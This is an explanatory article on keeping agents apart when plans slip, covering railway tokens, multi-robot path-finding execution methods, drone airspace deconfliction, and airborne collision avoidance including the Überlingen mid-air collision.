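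Interlocking applies the same idea to junctions. It links the controls for signals and points so that a signaller can't clear a signal for one route while a conflicting route is set. If the signaller turns a signal back to red in front of an approaching train, the train may be too close to stop, so the interlocking keeps the route locked until the train has passed through or has had enough time to stop. This prevents the signaller from giving another train a conflicting route while the first may still be acting on its cancelled permission.

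These systems can prevent a second permission, but a basic token system doesn't stop a driver from entering with the wrong token. At Abermule in Wales in January 1921, the token cabinets worked as designed, but station staff mistakenly gave a driver back the token for the section he had just left. He drove into the next section without reading it and collided with an express coming the other way with the correct token. The collision killed 17 people.

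At Boston, by contrast, two crews had permission to use the same crossing point at the same time. The controller had cleared the A319 to land more than a minute before he cleared the 737 to take off, and was relying on timing to keep them apart. A token for the crossing point would have prevented this, but it would also have reduced capacity considerably. Suppose, using invented figures, that a departing aircraft needs the token for 58 seconds, from its clearance until it has passed the crossing point. A landing aircraft needs it from 60 seconds before it reaches the runway, so that its crew can plan a go-around if they don't get it, until 25 seconds after. One takeoff and one landing then take 143 seconds, which allows about 25 such pairs an hour. If takeoffs can use the last minute of each approach, a pair takes 83 seconds, and the airport can handle about 43 pairs an hour. The capacity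 is lost because the token reserves the crossing point for the landing aircraft while it is still a minute from the runway.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it prevents | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A crashed or silent holder blocks others forever | Renewals, a wait after each crash, and possible overload when many leases run out together | A paused holder, or one with a slow clock, acts after the end |
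| Recheck at the moment of use | An agent acts on information that was true only earlier | An extra query, or a system that can check and act in one step | Conditions change after the check, or the check covers the wrong fact |
| Numbered permissions | A late command takes effect under an old permission | A reliable counter, and a resource that compares numbers | The resource can't refuse, or the newest permission is itself a mistake |
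| Physical exclusion | Two agents receive conflicting permissions | Idle capacity, and a stalled holder blocks everyone | An agent enters without permission or with the wrong token |

Numbered permissions are hard to apply to a runway, because a runway can't physically stop an aircraft from entering. The closest equivalent at Boston was the row of red lights, which depends on pilots seeing and obeying it. When a command is carried out by machinery, such as a crane or a valve, the machine's controller could compare numbers and ignore an old command.

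Rechecking also works differently for physical movement. A database can check a condition and change a record in one indivisible step, but a takeoff lasts many seconds, and the crossing point has to be free when the aircraft gets there. If the American crew had looked along the other runway before setting off again, they would have had to judge where the A319 would be half a minute later. The controller was better placed to judge this because he knew about both aircraft and could still tell one to wait.

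A simple fix for a case like Boston's would therefore combine expiry with a recheck. Any stop after the start of the takeoff roll would cancel the clearance, and the crew would have to ask for a new one. American 3161 would have had to make one radio call and probably wait briefly while the A319 landed. The rule would still fail if the crew forgot it, and the controller, believing the 737 had gone, would have had no reason to remind them.

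## Joint plans when one robot or drone falls behind or leaves its path

The Boston controller relied on timing to keep two aircraft apart at one crossing point. Software in an automated warehouse does the same for a whole fleet of robots wherever their routes cross, by planning all their movements together. Computer scientists call this problem multi-agent path finding. The map is usually a grid of cells, and in each time step a robot either stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. A solution gives every robot a route and a timetable, so that no two robots occupy the same cell at the same step or swap places. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case once there are many robots.

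Suppose robot R1 is due in cell X at step 3 and robot R2 is due there at step 4, after R1 has moved on. If a person walks in front of R1 and delays it by one step, R1 also arrives at step 4, and the two collide.

Even if sensors prevent a collision, a delay may make the plan impossible to complete. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) describes two robots that need the same cell, one to pass through and the other as its goal. If the first robot loses a single turn and everyone else keeps to the timetable, the second reaches the cell first and stays there, so the first can never reach its own goal.

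### Keeping the cell free for longer

One remedy is to build slack into the timetable. Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing*, call a plan *k*-robust if it stays collision-free when each robot is delayed by up to *k* steps. They prove that a plan has this property exactly when no robot enters a cell within *k* steps of another robot occupying it. With *k* = 1, X has to stay free at step 4, so R2 enters at step 5 or later. With *k* = 2, R2 enters at step 6 or later.

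The extra driving time is small. Atzmon and colleagues found that ten robots on an 8-by-8 grid needed 49 steps in total with no slack, 51 with *k* = 1 and 54 with *k* = 2. On a video-game map with more than 43,000 cells, the total hardly changed, because the robots had plenty of other routes.

Computing the plan gets harder as *k* increases. On a 16-by-16 grid with 15 robots and five minutes per problem, the paper's best search method solved 45 of 50 problems with *k* = 1, 19 with *k* = 3 and one with *k* = 7.

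The designer also has to choose *k* before knowing how long the delays will be. If each step takes one second, *k* would have to be 120 to cover a two-minute stop. *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023) applies the idea to warehouses where new tasks keep arriving, but its method still needs a new plan whenever a robot is delayed for more than *k* steps in a row. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) describes such plans as generally inadequate for crashes and very long delays.

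### Waiting for the robot instead of the clock

R2 needs confirmation that R1 has left X, rather than the current time. If R2 waits for R1 to report that it has left, the length of R1's delay doesn't affect safety, whether it is one step or a thousand.

In *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (2019), Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues from the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics turned this into a method for whole fleets. Their method converts a finished timetable into an action dependency graph, in which each node is one action by one robot, such as "R1 moves out of X". An arrow from one action to another means the second may not start until the first has finished. Some arrows order a robot's own actions. The rest connect different robots wherever their routes share a cell, so one arrow runs from "R1 moves out of X" to "R2 moves into X". A central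 program sends R2 the command to enter X only after R1 has reported that it is out.

Some valid timetables leave robots stuck after this conversion. For example, a timetable can have four robots in a 2-by-2 block all move round one place at the same instant. In the graph, each robot waits for the next, so none of them moves. The program can detect such a loop before any robot sets off. *CREST* (2026) shows, for robots that rearrange shelves, that a 1-robust plan can't contain one. Every arrow between robots in such a plan leads to an action at a later step, so following the arrows never leads back to the start.

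For the guarantee to hold, Hönig and colleagues assume that a robot eventually finishes each action, reports this promptly and stays close to its planned route. They also require a floor plan in which a parked robot never blocks another robot. Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues state the condition on delays most clearly in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025): a delay can be any finite length.

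Hönig and colleagues used Amazon's simulator to run 50 robots that carried shelves to eight picking stations. The stations were in use 24% of the time over 500 seconds, compared with 9% when every robot waited for all the others after each step. There were no collisions, but such a short simulation is weak evidence about rare events, and the proof is stronger evidence of safety. In a second test, the team ran six physical robots with six virtual ones, slowed one robot and put a virtual obstacle in the way. Again there were no collisions.

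### RMTRACK

Cap, Gregoire and Frazzoli (2016), in *Provably Safe and Deadlock-Free Execution of Multi-Robot Plans under Delaying Disturbances*, had already used the same idea in RMTRACK, a rule that each robot applies before every step. RMTRACK measures a robot's progress by the plan step it has reached, regardless of how much time has passed. If robot *i* is at plan step *x* and robot *j* is further behind at step *y*, robot *i* may advance to step *x* + 1 only if its planned position there is clear of all of *j*'s planned positions from step *y* to step *x* + 1.

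In the 1-robust version of the example, R2 has reached step 4 and is due to enter X at step 5, but R1 is stuck at step 2. R1's positions from step 2 to step 5 include X, so R2 stays where it is. Once R1 reaches step 4, it has passed X, and R2 may enter.

The proof that robots never collide holds only if the original plan has a margin of one step. Two robots at the same plan step don't check each other, so one can move ahead just as the other unexpectedly stops. In the original timetable, with R2 due at step 4, that would put both robots in X.

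The robots provably never deadlock, because each one waits only for robots that are further behind in the plan. The robot furthest behind is therefore always free to move, and every robot eventually arrives as long as no disturbance stops one forever.

Cap and colleagues tested the rule in simulation with up to 50 robots, each of which had a fixed chance of being forced to stop in any given second. They compared it with stopping the whole team whenever one robot stops, which becomes much slower as the team grows. If 50 robots each stand still 10% of the time, all of them are free to move in only 0.5% of seconds, so a 25-second trip takes about 80 minutes. A robot delayed only by its own stops would need about 28 seconds. Travel times under RMTRACK stayed close to this kind of lower bound in all three simulated buildings.

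They also tested ORCA, a reactive method in which robots have no joint plan and steer around each other as they meet. The robots often deadlocked, and increasingly so as the disturbances grew. One reason seems to be that ORCA relies on each robot making half of the avoiding movement, and a robot that has to stand still doesn't make its half.

RMTRACK needs to know how far along every robot is, while the dependency graph needs only a message when an action ends. Both keep the order in the original plan, which can be wasteful. Atzmon and colleagues compared several policies for 20 robots on an 8-by-8 grid, with a 10% chance of delay at every move:

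| Policy | Total steps until all robots arrive | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else waits after each delay | 521 | Almost none |
| Robots keep the planned order at each cell | 128 | Almost none |
| New plan only when a collision is one step away | 126 | 2.5 seconds |
| New plan after every delay | 111 | 27 seconds |

Keeping the order gives most of the benefit with almost no computing. The method in the last row saves another 13% of the steps, but it takes 27 seconds to compute, which is a long time for robots that are already moving.

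### When R1 never leaves

None of these guarantees covers the case where R1 breaks down permanently in X. R2 then waits forever for a report. If R2 is standing in a cell that R3 needs, R3 waits too, and Zahrádka and colleagues note that this waiting can spread to the whole fleet. This is a failure of liveness, since the robots do not collide.

A lease would not help here, because R1 is still in X after the lease expires. A timeout can only prompt the planner to look for another route.

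A false report is worse because it makes the plan unsafe. Suppose R1's wheels slip and it reports leaving X while it is still halfway in. The program marks the action as finished and sends R2. The graph can't reveal the mistake because it contains only what robots have reported. The remaining protection is a second source of information, such as a camera above the floor or R2's own obstacle sensor. In the system built by Hönig and colleagues, a robot that senses an unexpected obstacle stops, discards its queued commands and alerts the planner. This works only if R2 can stop within its sensor's range.

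A robot that leaves its route is a problem for a similar reason. If R1 turns into cell Z, which is not on its route, no arrow in the graph makes other robots wait for R1 there, so robots due in Z will keep driving in. The sensible fallback is to stop nearby robots until someone locates R1, but the method does not include this.

Warehouses that use other methods have these problems too. Reservation tables are common in industry, and with them each robot plans alone and books the cells it will use. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that the dependency graph offers the same robustness as these tables. Under either method, a dead robot blocks its cell, even for a robot that has booked the cell or is next in line for it.

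### Changing the order or the route

If R1 is late but still moving, the simplest improvement is to let R2 go first. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) introduced a version of the graph in which each arrow between robots has a matching arrow in the opposite direction, and an optimiser repeatedly chooses between the two while the robots drive. A later method, the bidirectional temporal plan graph, finds the places where either order is free of loops before the robots set off. The robots then go through those places in the order they arrive.

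Sometimes a late robot needs a new route as well as a change in the order. Zahrádka and colleagues give an example in which a red and a blue robot both plan to use a narrow corridor, with red going first. If red is very late, blue would do better to go first, but it would then park at its goal and block red. Red would need a new plan that takes it the longer way round.

New plans take time to compute, so a system has to choose when to replan. Zahrádka and colleagues use the dependency graph to keep updating the expected finishing time of every action, and from this they estimate the effect of the accumulated delays. Their system replans when the estimate suggests that a better plan may exist. In 1,300 simulated experiments, this reduced the effect of a blockage by 27.37% on average, compared with 7.00% when they replanned at random moments. Even with the better timing, nearly three quarters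 of the effect remained. *Should I Replan?* (2026) presents a method that learns to predict whether a new plan will help.

*Local Solution Repair for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (Schneider, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repairs only the part of the plan where robots are backtracking or idling in a crowd. It reports about 5.9% more completed tasks in simulated warehouses. The method targets everyday inefficiency, so this figure doesn't measure how well it would handle a robot that has stopped working.

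Recent work handles breakdowns by closing off part of the floor. The simulator in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026) can make a vehicle fail and then marks a safety corridor that the other vehicles must plan around. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) proposes "dead zones" for the same purpose. This restores liveness for robots that have another route, but robots stuck behind the failed one in a single-lane aisle still have to wait for a person to remove it.

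Replanning and waiting work best together. Hönig and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to replan for 50 robots. During that time, the old dependency graph keeps the fleet safe. Robots that don't depend on the broken robot carry on, and the rest stop. The planner first decides which actions the robots will still complete under the old plan, then starts the new plan from the positions they will have reached. If those actions include any by the broken robot, the planner has to remove them before making the new plan.

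Some methods work without a central planner. Fioravantes and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether the fleet can still finish on time after one robot has lost one turn, so they accept finishing slightly late. In their first protocol, a robot looks around before it enters a cell and gives way to any robot that has lost a turn. After *k* lost turns, the fleet finishes at most *k* turns late. But to handle a delay of *k* turns, robots have to check up to *k* cells away, and a delay of *k* + 1 can cause a deadlock or worse.

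In their second protocol, every robot leaves a marker in each cell it visits, and the plan specifies how many others should visit that cell before it. R2 looks at X, counts the markers and enters once R1's is there. This needs no radio and works for delays of any length, but if R1 breaks down before reaching X, its marker never appears and R2 keeps waiting.

### Drones flown by different companies

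A warehouse robot uses little energy while it waits, but a hovering drone drains its battery, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover at all. Drones in the same airspace may also belong to competing companies that won't let a rival's planner control their fleets.

ASTM F3548-21, a 2021 standard from ASTM International, coordinates plans instead of aircraft. Each operator uses a service supplier, which may be its own software. Before a flight, the supplier describes the operator's intent as one or more volumes of airspace, each with a start and end time. For example, a drone might reserve a corridor 100 metres wide from 10:02 to 10:05. A shared directory shows which other suppliers have flights planned nearby, and the suppliers exchange the details directly. Checking for overlaps this way before takeoff is called strategic deconfliction.

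Two suppliers could check at the same moment and both find the airspace free. To prevent conflicting registrations, every registered plan has a version code that changes whenever the plan does. To register a flight, a supplier must present the current codes of all relevant plans in the area. If someone else has registered or changed a plan in the meantime, the codes don't match and the directory refuses the request.

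Once a plan is in the system, it is always in one of four states:

| State | Situation | What the operator does | What others can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan has passed the check, but the flight hasn't started | Activates the plan before takeoff | The drone will use only these volumes |
| Activated | The drone is flying or about to | Keeps it inside the volumes | The same |
| Nonconforming | The drone has left its volumes, and the operator expects to get it back | Declares the deviation and publishes new volumes where the drone may be | The new volumes, and the drone's position on request |
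| Contingent | The operator can't return the flight to its plan | Publishes volumes for the rest of the flight, which cannot become Activated again | The new volumes until the flight ends |

The supplier detects deviations through conformance monitoring, which continuously compares the drone's actual position with its planned one. The supplier doesn't have to present anyone's version codes to declare a deviation. This makes sense because a stray drone would still be in the way if its position were not recorded.

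In assume-guarantee terms, a drone in the last two states has replaced its guarantee with a weaker one. Other operators can no longer assume that it will stay in its corridor, only that it will stay within a larger space. If the drone isn't responding, even this weaker guarantee rests only on how far the drone can physically travel. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere within 300 metres of its last known position after 20 seconds.

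Suppliers with flights nearby get the new volumes, but the other operators receive no instructions, and each decides whether to turn, land or carry on. Two operators could therefore move into each other's way when reacting to the same stray drone. The standard leaves last-moment avoidance to other systems.

### The time budget

A warning is useful only if the other drone still has time to act on it. Detecting the deviation, sending the message, choosing a manoeuvre and completing it must together take less time than remains before the conflict.

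In this example, again with invented numbers, drone A leaves its corridor at 15 metres per second and heads for drone B's route, 200 metres away. Both drones will reach the crossing point in 13.3 seconds. B can avoid A by descending 15 metres at 3 metres per second.

| Stage | Software decides | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, after three position reports outside the corridor | 3 s | 3 s |
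| Message from A's supplier to B's operator | 2 s | 2 s |
| Decision | 1 s | 10 s |
| Descent | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 11 s | 20 s |

With software responding, B is clear of A with 2.3 seconds to spare, but with a person responding, B is 6.7 seconds too late. For the human response to be safe, the corridors would have to be at least 300 metres apart, which A covers in 20 seconds. The required spacing therefore depends on reaction time, and a faster operator needs less airspace.

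Other drones have less time to react if A stops reporting its position as it leaves its corridor. Suppose A's supplier waits 10 seconds for a missing report before raising the alarm. Even with software deciding, the total time is then 18 seconds, and the corridors need to be 270 metres apart. A shorter wait would allow closer corridors, but brief losses of signal would then make other drones dive unnecessarily.

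Warehouse robots have the same problem if they exchange messages only every *T* steps. Atzmon and colleagues show that robots which repair or replace their plan after learning of a delay need a *T*-robust plan, because a robot could lose *T* steps before its delay is reported. Robots that wait for each other's reports stay safe without such a plan, so a late message makes them wait longer but doesn't risk a loss like that of drone B. With ten robots and a 10% chance of delay per move, the total rose from 49 steps with immediate messages to 66 with messages every six steps.

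Drone companies have begun to share airspace. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages in the same airspace near Dallas without human observers along the route, using traffic management software to keep their drones apart.

In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, one following the other, hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Sharing flight plans does not guard against this kind of collision, because a crane has no flight plan. A check against other operators' volumes would not have found the crane unless someone had entered it as a restriction. The loss of the first drone could have helped the second only if someone had detected it and worked out the cause before the second drone reached the crane.

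### US rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight

US operators have needed individual waivers or exemptions to fly drones out of their pilots' sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these with general rules, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The proposal also covers supporting services, including drone traffic management, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

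The FAA published the proposed Part 108 rule on 7 August 2025. A presidential order had asked for the final rule by 1 February 2026, but a government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed it, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making the text public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that it was still under review in early December, a few days before the legal deadline of 7 December. The Transportation Department's chief of staff told an industry event in July that the published proposal was "very much what's coming".

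More than half of the original comments on the FAA's proposed drone rule dealt with who has to give way. According to *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026), a drone would usually have right of way over a crewed aircraft. The drone would have to yield if the aircraft is broadcasting its position, if the aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, if the two are in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or if they are over the most densely populated areas.

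This puts the duty to yield on the pilot who is least able to carry it out. A small drone is hard to see from a cockpit, and a pilot who doesn't see it will deviate from the rule without knowing. If the aircraft isn't broadcasting its position, the drone needs another way to detect it, such as a camera or radar. Otherwise, neither the pilot nor the drone will detect that the rule has failed. According to AVweb, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

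## What agents do once the plan has failed

The drone standard leaves last-moment avoidance to other systems. Airliners carry one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about a nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues a resolution advisory instructing them to climb or descend. It works without a controller, a flight plan or ground equipment. The United States began requiring it on airliners with more than 30 seats at the end of 1993, and Europe followed in 2000. The resolution advisory at Las Vegas in 2013 came from such a system.

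### How TCAS picks a direction

1. The system sends a radio query to the aircraft around it, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The time a reply takes gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
2. Every second, the system estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest, mainly by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" at about 48 seconds. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, if the aircraft will also be too close in height.
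3. To choose the advisory, it compares a climb with a descent and picks the one that leaves more vertical distance. It avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude where it can.
4. It sends its choice to the other aircraft. If it has chosen to pass below, the message rules out passing below for the other aircraft, whose system then has to choose a climb.
5. Both systems might choose the same direction at the same instant. Every aircraft has a unique 24-bit address, and in a tie the aircraft with the higher address switches.
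6. The system keeps recalculating. It can strengthen or weaken the advisory, or reverse it.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a collision near Überlingen, gives the actual figures for these steps. When the advisories came, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds. One aircraft was 25 or 50 feet lower, so its system chose a descent and the other's chose a climb. If both systems had chosen the same direction, the lower aircraft would have had to switch because it had the higher address.

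TCAS assumes that a pilot starts the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. In 35 seconds, that moves each aircraft about 700 feet and puts them about 1,400 feet apart. If one pilot stays level, the other still gets about 700 feet away. The design can therefore cope with a pilot who ignores the advisory, but a pilot who flies opposite to it cancels out the other's manoeuvre.

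### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. They collided at night, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

One controller was running all of Zurich's airspace from two adjacent workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He didn't know that the visual conflict alert was off because technicians were working on the radar system. The telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also down. A late flight into Friedrichshafen took up most of his attention.

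The times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew call Zurich at 36,000 feet, 21 seconds after the Boeing has reached the same height, and the controller doesn't notice the conflict |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert sounds at the control centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers try eleven times to telephone Zurich and can't get through |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which an ordinary descent by the Tupolev would have kept the required separation |
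| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units announce traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, the Tupolev begins to descend. TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction. He then tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is to their right, when it is to their left |
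| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Each instruction would have worked without the other. If either aircraft had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller was relying on the Boeing to hold its height, while the Boeing's TCAS instruction depended on the Tupolev not descending. The controller and the TCAS had no way of checking with each other.

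The controller could have learned about the Boeing's descent from radar or radio, but both were slow. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and first showed a clear descent at 21:35:24, 8 seconds before the collision. The radio report came 23 seconds after the advisory, because the channel was busy and the copilot had been away from his seat. Both Boeing pilots then started speaking at the same time, and another aircraft was calling on the controller's second frequency.

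### Conflicting guidance on priority

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out the system's instruction to climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" Four seconds after the copilot's first remark, the controller interrupted them with a second call.

The crew's written guidance didn't settle the question. The BFU compared the documents in force that night:

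| Document | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Flight procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Advisories assist pilots, who keep "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict |
| ICAO's technical annex on surveillance and collision avoidance | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory without delay |
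| Tupolev operations manual | Obeying controllers is among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and manoeuvring against an advisory is forbidden |
| Boeing operator's manual | Start the manoeuvre immediately and never go the opposite way |

The Tupolev's manual therefore supported both sides of the argument in the cockpit. Russia's rules of the air also called for a pilot with another aircraft on his left at the same height to descend, as the controller had instructed. Those rules didn't apply over Germany, and the BFU found that right of way played no practical role in the accident. The crew had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and its pilots had reportedly never dealt with a TCAS alert in flight.

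The BFU listed the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and the staffing at Zurich as systemic causes. Three countries disagreed with parts of these findings, and the BFU published the countries' statements in the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more emphasis on the failings of the Swiss air traffic company.

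Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew couldn't follow the advisory to climb because they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller reported traffic above them at 36,000. This may help explain why they kept descending, but it doesn't explain the first few seconds, because the Tupolev was still close to 36,000 feet when the advisory came. Russia also said the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, since they could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. But they would have had to work out from a radio call to another crew that their own advisory was wrong.

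Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev descended through its assigned height of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute. If it had levelled off there, it would have passed only about 110 feet above the Boeing.

### The warning from Japan

Much the same thing had happened 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines 747 was climbing towards 39,000 feet near a DC-10 of the same airline at 37,000. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but told the 747 instead. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

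The trainee's supervisor tried to correct the mistake by ordering the 747 to climb, but called it flight 957, which did not exist, instead of flight 907. The 747's crew saw the DC-10 in time to dodge it, and the aircraft passed about 135 metres apart, but the manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747. At Überlingen, darkness and a closing speed of about 365 metres per second ruled out this kind of escape.

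In July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision, Japan's investigators published a report asking ICAO to make clear that advisories always take precedence over controllers' instructions.

### Giving the advisory priority

The BFU made a similar recommendation on 1 October 2002, and ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions until the conflict is over.

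A rule giving priority to the controller would also have been consistent, but worse. TCAS updates every second and exchanges messages with the other aircraft, whereas the controller at Überlingen had a radar picture up to 12 seconds old and had warned only one of the crews. The drawback of the chosen rule is that an aircraft may leave its assigned height and come closer to a third one, while the controller is temporarily not responsible for keeping them apart.

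The rule doesn't help a controller who hasn't heard about the advisory. In 2011, an Airbus A319 and a small business jet were converging near Fribourg in Switzerland. Both crews followed their advisories, with the Airbus descending and the jet climbing. Nine seconds later, a controller told the jet to descend, and its crew obeyed. The two aircraft came within about 100 feet of each other. Some countries now send advisories automatically to controllers' screens, as the BFU had recommended, but ICAO has no provisions on how controllers should use them.

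Pilots also don't always fly the advisory correctly. In a December 2017 guide, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, put the share of inaccurate responses at about 25%. In an analysis of radar recordings around Boston that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published in 2007, only about 13% of responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes, and nearly a quarter went the wrong way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb, so these figures don't measure how often crews put themselves in danger.

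Pilots get little practice at following advisories outside the simulator. An advisory occurs about once in 1,000 flight hours on short- and medium-haul aircraft and once in 3,000 on long-haul ones. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every 15 months on short- and medium-haul flights and about every four years on long-haul ones. Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the advisory itself, which removes the pilot's delay in responding and the temptation to disregard it.

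### Reversing the advisory

If one pilot goes the wrong way, the best response is usually to change the other pilot's instruction. Both aircraft at Überlingen had TCAS version 7, which could reverse an instruction under certain conditions. At least 9 seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least 4 had to remain. The new direction had to be expected to give more vertical distance than the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction. These conditions keep the system from reversing instructions so often that pilots stop trusting it.

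The two aircraft never met the conditions for TCAS to reverse its advisories. They descended at nearly the same rate and were still less than 100 feet apart in height 8 seconds before the collision. Eurocontrol's engineers had designed a change to the reversal logic before the accident. When they simulated the encounter with the change, TCAS reversed the advisories, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had complied.

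A late reversal gives much less separation than an early one. At 21:35:10, TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster. If it had told the Boeing to climb instead, we estimate from the recorded speeds that the aircraft would have been about 1,000 feet apart after the remaining 22 seconds. A reversal at 21:35:22 would have left them only about 230 feet apart. Both estimates assume that the Boeing's pilot reacted in 2.5 seconds and pulled up at about a third of a g, and that the Tupolev kept descending at the same rate. Most of the separation comes from the Tupolev's own descent, because a reversal leaves the deviating aircraft on its path and moves the other one out of its way.

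Version 7.1 includes a later form of this change. It monitors whether each aircraft is complying and can reverse the advisories when both aircraft move in the same vertical direction and stay close in height. It also replaced the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "level off". Europe made version 7.1 compulsory for existing airliners from December 2015.

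### ACAS X

TCAS relies on hand-written rules and thresholds, which did not cover the situation that led to the Überlingen collision. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a successor, ACAS X, for the FAA. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move, how accurate the measurements are and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the advisories from these.

The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For every combination of distance, height and vertical speed, it finds the expected penalty for each possible advisory, assuming the best choices afterwards. The results go into a large table. In flight, measurements don't give the exact situation, so the system averages the table's entries over the situations the measurements allow and chooses the advisory with the lowest average penalty.

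As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 1 point to an advisory. If the risk of collision is 0.02% without an advisory and 0.005% with one, the expected penalty is 2 points for waiting and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points for alerting, so the system alerts. If both risks are half as large, the expected penalty is 1 point for waiting and 1.25 points for alerting, so it waits. The designers can also account for the chance that a pilot responds late or not at all.

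ACAS X does away with many of the hand-written conditions, but it depends on an accurate model. If the model underestimates how often pilots go the wrong way, the system will rely on them too much. Aircraft with ACAS X still exchange messages about direction so that they can coordinate with aircraft that have TCAS.

ACAS X has not replaced TCAS in the United States. FAA guidance allows ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, alongside versions 7.0 and 7.1 of TCAS and an updated form of the older 6.04A, with restrictions in some airspace. A newer aircraft can therefore still encounter an aircraft that has the reversal logic in use in 2002.

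### When the other aircraft can't answer

None of these systems can avoid an aircraft it doesn't detect. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the 737. The Embraer's transponder had been switched off by accident, which disabled its own TCAS and meant the 737's TCAS couldn't detect it.

If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, only one crew gets an advisory. That crew can usually get far enough away on its own, as long as the other aircraft doesn't climb or descend with it.

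Close to the ground, descending may be more dangerous than the other aircraft. The Tupolev's manual stated that TCAS would issue no resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent or 1,100 feet in a climb. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington National airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's system had announced traffic, but it couldn't issue a resolution advisory at that height. This last safeguard is therefore missing around runways, where go-arounds and late takeoffs make conflicts likely.

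### Rule 17 at sea

Ships have no equivalent of the message that makes two aircraft choose opposite directions, so the international collision regulations assign roles in advance. When two power-driven ships in sight of each other are crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other is the stand-on ship, and Rule 17 sets out what it does if the give-way ship fails to act.

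| Situation | Stand-on ship |
|---|---|
| The give-way ship still has time to keep clear | Must hold its course and speed |
| The give-way ship is apparently not taking proper action | May manoeuvre to avoid a collision |
| The give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone | Must do whatever will best help to avoid one |

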